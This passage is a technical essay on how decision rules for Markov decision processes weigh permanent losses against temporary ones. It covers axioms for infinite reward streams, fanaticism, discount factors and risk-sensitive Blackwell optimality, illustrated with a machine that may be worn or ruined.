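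Shakerinava and colleagues assume a single outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. From this they derive a list of two utilities. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and compares expected utility only if those probabilities are equal. A modeller could choose a one-off harm, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, as the unsafe outcome, whereas ranking losses by their order doesn't allow this. But the unsafe outcome has no degrees, so wear and ruin would be equally bad if the modeller counted both as unsafe. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives suit only cases where people can't trade one aim for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

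### Treating all times alike

Continuity fails because a permanent loss outweighs every temporary one, which follows from some plausible axioms about time. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) begins with five axioms for comparing infinite streams of expected rewards.

| Axiom | What it requires | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More reward at one step, and no less at any other, is better | Comparing only long-run averages |
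| Anonymity | Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference | Discounting at a fixed γ below 1 |
| Consistency with finite horizons | If one stream is better whenever both stop after n steps, for every large enough n, it is at least as good overall | Ranking two streams only if one eventually never falls below the other |
| Stationarity | Putting the same reward in front of both streams doesn't change their ranking | Comparing totals only at even-numbered steps |
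| Additivity | Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking | Comparing totals of cubed rewards |

Cubing rewards violates additivity because it gives large rewards extra weight. Rewards of 3 and 0 then beat rewards of 2 and 2, by 27 to 16. If we add 1 to the second reward of each pair, 3 and 1 lose to 2 and 3, by 28 to 35.

Three of the axioms (anonymity, additivity and monotonicity), together with transitivity, are enough to give permanent losses priority. Suppose careful running earns 1 per step, while another option pays a bonus of a million now but earns only 0.999 per step. A third stream earns 1 for two billion steps and 0.999 from then on. It differs from the option with the bonus at only finitely many steps, over which it earns a million more in total. Anonymity and additivity together let us move reward between steps without making a stream better or worse, so by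 monotonicity the third stream is better than the option with the bonus. Careful running never earns less than the third stream and eventually earns more, so it is better than the third stream and, by transitivity, better than the option with the bonus. The same argument works for a bonus of any size and any positive loss per step.

The argument doesn't justify treating a small chance of wear as a smaller, certain amount of wear. Jonsson assumes this by defining preferences over expected rewards, and notes that the framework therefore can't represent risk aversion. Someone could accept the axioms about time and still deny that a tiny risk of permanent loss outranks every finite loss.

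Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies all five axioms, any policy it ranks best among the stationary policies of a finite MDP is also best by the average overtaking criterion, which is equivalent to bias optimality there. He could not determine whether the theorem needs the third axiom.

He obtains the whole ranking of these streams by replacing anonymity and two of the other axioms with a compensation principle, which holds that a stream is exactly as good as the same stream delayed by one step, with its long-run average filling the empty first step. For a machine that earns 1 per step, the compensation for a one-step delay is 1. Monotonicity, additivity and the compensation principle together select the average overtaking criterion.

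These results justify the hierarchy only as far as order 0. Anonymity contradicts Blackwell optimality because it makes a postponed reward as good as a prompt one. An owner who prefers the careful start of a new machine to the delayed one has to care about time for its own sake.

### Endless streams of welfare

If each reward is the welfare of a generation, anonymity means that no generation counts for more than another. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting the welfare of later generations "ethically indefensible". *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) proposes discounting the difference between two streams of welfare and letting the discount factor approach 1. One stream is at least as good as another if the lim inf of the discounted difference (the lowest value that it keeps approaching) is zero or more. This is Veinott's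 condition for n = 0, with generations in place of steps.

The older overtaking criterion counts one stream as at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high at every horizon beyond some point. It can't compare the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … with the stream ½, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, because the first total is ahead by a half at odd horizons and behind by a half at even ones. The two are equally good under the limit criterion. Both criteria give permanent losses priority over finite ones, since the total of a stream with a lower average eventually falls behind by more than any fixed amount.

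*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) gives axioms for judging streams by their long-run average alone, a criterion that corresponds to gain optimality. Under this criterion, an epidemic that does no lasting damage to average welfare counts as no loss.

No explicitly described ranking that satisfies monotonicity and anonymity can compare every pair of streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld give the example of a stream with alternating, ever longer runs of 0s and 1s. The loss from delaying it by one generation keeps varying between 0.75 and 1 as the discount factor approaches 1, so the limit criterion can't rank that loss against a one-off loss of 0.8. A stationary policy in a finite MDP never produces such a stream. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an online post about Jonsson's work, suggests that people may only need to compare streams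 from finite MDPs in practice, since a person's brain can plausibly be in only finitely many states, though it notes that any such model has a positive probability of being wrong.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Philosophers have debated whether to judge even the tiniest risks by their expected loss. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism as the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is even worse, and likewise for good outcomes. The sensitive ranking is more extreme, because a fanatic may require a larger disaster whenever the probability gets smaller. Under the sensitive ranking, permanent wear of 0.001 per step outweighs a finite loss of a million, however small the chance of the wear, as long as it is above zero.

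In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. *Summary*, Francis's short guide to the paper, illustrates timidity with a person who runs out of toilet paper because they stay at home for fear of being killed by a car on the way to the shops.

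The sensitive ranking is transitive, but it leads to both reckless and timid behaviour when orders differ. Under this ranking, an owner should give up any one-off sum for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a slight permanent improvement, and should refuse any one-off sum that comes with a one-in-a-trillion risk of slight permanent wear.

However, rejecting the ranking is harder than these examples suggest. Suppose an operator must choose between a certain breakdown of a million steps and a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin. A one-in-a-billion risk of a breakdown lasting two million billion steps has an expected loss of two million steps' income, twice that of the certain breakdown. The same risk of ruin is worse still, because ruin is worse than any breakdown. An operator who prefers the risk of ruin to the certain breakdown must therefore either stop judging risks by expected loss when breakdowns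 are very long or give up transitivity.

Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism has severe drawbacks. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trade-offs. They must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their judgements must depend on remote events that their choice doesn't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. They also often fail to rank lotteries the way they already know they would if they learned more.

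These arguments support fanaticism but not the special status of permanent losses. Maximising expected utility is already fanatical if finite utilities can be arbitrarily large, and it satisfies continuity. One can therefore accept all of Wilkinson's conclusions and still treat wear of 0.001 per step as a finite harm. Tiny differences in probability can also have extreme effects on the sensitive ranking. Raising the risk of wear from exactly zero to 10^(−100) is enough to outweigh a finite loss of a million.

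### The price that a discount factor sets

A defender can reply that continuity fails only in the limit as γ approaches 1, which no real agent reaches. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes seven axioms for rational choice over time, including continuity, and proves that the preferences of an agent with any fixed γ below 1 satisfy all seven. Such an agent will accept some risk of ruin to avoid a scratch. If the scratch is a loss of 5, the highest risk it will accept is 5(1−γ), which is 5 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 per cent at γ = 0.9999.

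The discount factor alone then determines how much a permanent loss weighs against a finite one, because each unit of gain is worth 1/(1−γ) units of one-off reward. An engineer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes permanent losses a hundred times as important, perhaps without intending any judgement about risk.

The seven axioms don't determine how much a permanent loss should weigh against a finite one. They allow a discount factor that varies with the state and action and sometimes exceeds 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. One of them, horizon continuity, excludes the limiting ranking. It requires that following a policy for n steps and then switching to another be worth nearly as much as following it for ever, once n is large enough. The limiting ranking violates this because running the machine with care for n steps and then ruining it has a gain of 0 for every n, while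 running it with care for ever has a gain of 1.

The defence and the objection are compatible. In a given finite MDP, if γ is above the Blackwell threshold, an agent with ordinary, continuous preferences chooses the same policies as one that compares lists. But no γ is high enough for every model, since for any fixed γ, a large enough one-off cost or a small enough probability of permanent loss can reverse the choice.

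### When the later orders matter

If the gain always comes first, the later orders can affect a decision only when two options have exactly the same gain, and it's not obvious that this ever happens. For two unrelated machines with randomly chosen earnings, the probability of a tie is zero.

But exact ties occur whenever policies differ only in transient states. The careful, delayed and rough starts of a new machine all lead to the same working state, so their gains stay equal even if the engineer changes every reward slightly. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that Blackwell optimal policies also reduce transient costs to some degree. Denis suggests that this is why some optimal policies seem better than others. In a communicating MDP, where no action is catastrophic, every choice between single actions depends on the later orders.

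Changing the transition probabilities can break these ties. Suppose a careful start carries a 2 × 10^(−15) risk of ruin and a rough start a 10^(−15) risk. The rough start is then better however large the loss from the scratch, although detecting the difference in risk would require observing an enormous number of starts. The later orders therefore matter only if the modeller sets many tiny risks to exactly zero or makes them exactly equal.

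*VNM expected utility theory*, an online post, suggests a more modest reading of indifference, in which the person doesn't care enough to sacrifice any likelihood of something important. A tie in the gain then means only that avoiding a scratch isn't worth any risk of a permanent loss, not that the scratch is harmless.

An operator who instead ignores every risk below one in a hundred million could take a one-in-a-billion risk of ruin at every step. The machine would then last a billion steps on average, and its gain would be 0.

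Another option is to treat gains as equal if they differ by less than 0.000001, and then compare biases. Suppose three policies have gains of 1, 1 − 0.0000006 and 1 − 0.0000012, and biases of 0, 1 and 2. The second beats the first on bias, and the third beats the second on bias, but the first beats the third on gain. The operator's preferences form a cycle, which is the third of Beckstead and Thomas's unattractive properties. Boone and Tuynman's learning algorithm also uses a tolerance, but theirs shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

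### Agents that dislike risk

So far, a 1 per cent chance of ruin has counted the same as certain wear of 0.01. Some engineers and economists instead judge a random total reward S by its entropic utility,

(1/κ) ln E[e^(κS)].

A negative κ represents risk aversion, and a positive κ represents risk seeking. As κ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary expectation. With κ = −1, an equal chance of 0 or 10 is worth only about 0.69.

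*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains why the classical proof that a Blackwell optimal policy exists doesn't work here. After n steps, discounting has multiplied all remaining rewards by γ^n, so the agent behaves as if its κ had also been multiplied by γ^n. Its best policy can therefore change over time. The classical proof compares finitely many stationary policies, but there are infinitely many policies that change over time.

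*Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) proves that a modified result still holds. If γ is close enough to 1, using the best discounted policy's step-n rule at every step is optimal for the long-run average of entropic utility. How close γ must be depends on n. The theorem connects discounting with the long-run average but doesn't provide a counterpart to the bias or the later orders.

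In a simplified version of Pitera and Stettner's example, an agent chooses at every other step between a gamble and a cautious option. The gamble gives a 50 per cent chance of 8 at the next step, while the cautious option gives 1 now and a 10 per cent chance of 8 at the next step. The expected reward is 4 for the gamble and 1.8 for the cautious option, but at κ = −1 their entropic utilities are about 0.69 and 1.11. The gamble becomes better once κ rises above about −0.58. An agent that starts at κ = −1 is therefore cautious for about 55 steps if γ = 0.99, or about 550 if γ = 0.999, and always gambles after that. As γ approaches 1, the switch moves beyond any given step, so in the limit the agent is always cautious.

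The theorem doesn't cover catastrophic actions. Pitera and Stettner assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step. Bäuerle and colleagues use weaker conditions, but these also exclude a machine that can either keep working or stay ruined.

We can nevertheless calculate the long-run average of entropic utility for such a machine. Suppose a careless action ruins it with probability p and otherwise leaves it earning 1 per step. Over n steps, the average is

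(1/(nκ)) ln[(1−p)e^(κn) + p].

If κ is negative, e^(κn) tends to 0 as n grows while p stays fixed, so the average tends to 0, as if ruin were certain. If κ is positive, the average tends to 1, as if there were no risk. With κ = −0.01 and p = 10^(−9), the risk of ruin begins to dominate after about 2,000 steps, and by 10,000 steps the average has fallen to about 0.21. Risk aversion therefore gives permanent losses even more extreme priority. By this measure, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is as bad as ruin itself, so the agent has no reason to reduce a risk it can't remove entirely.
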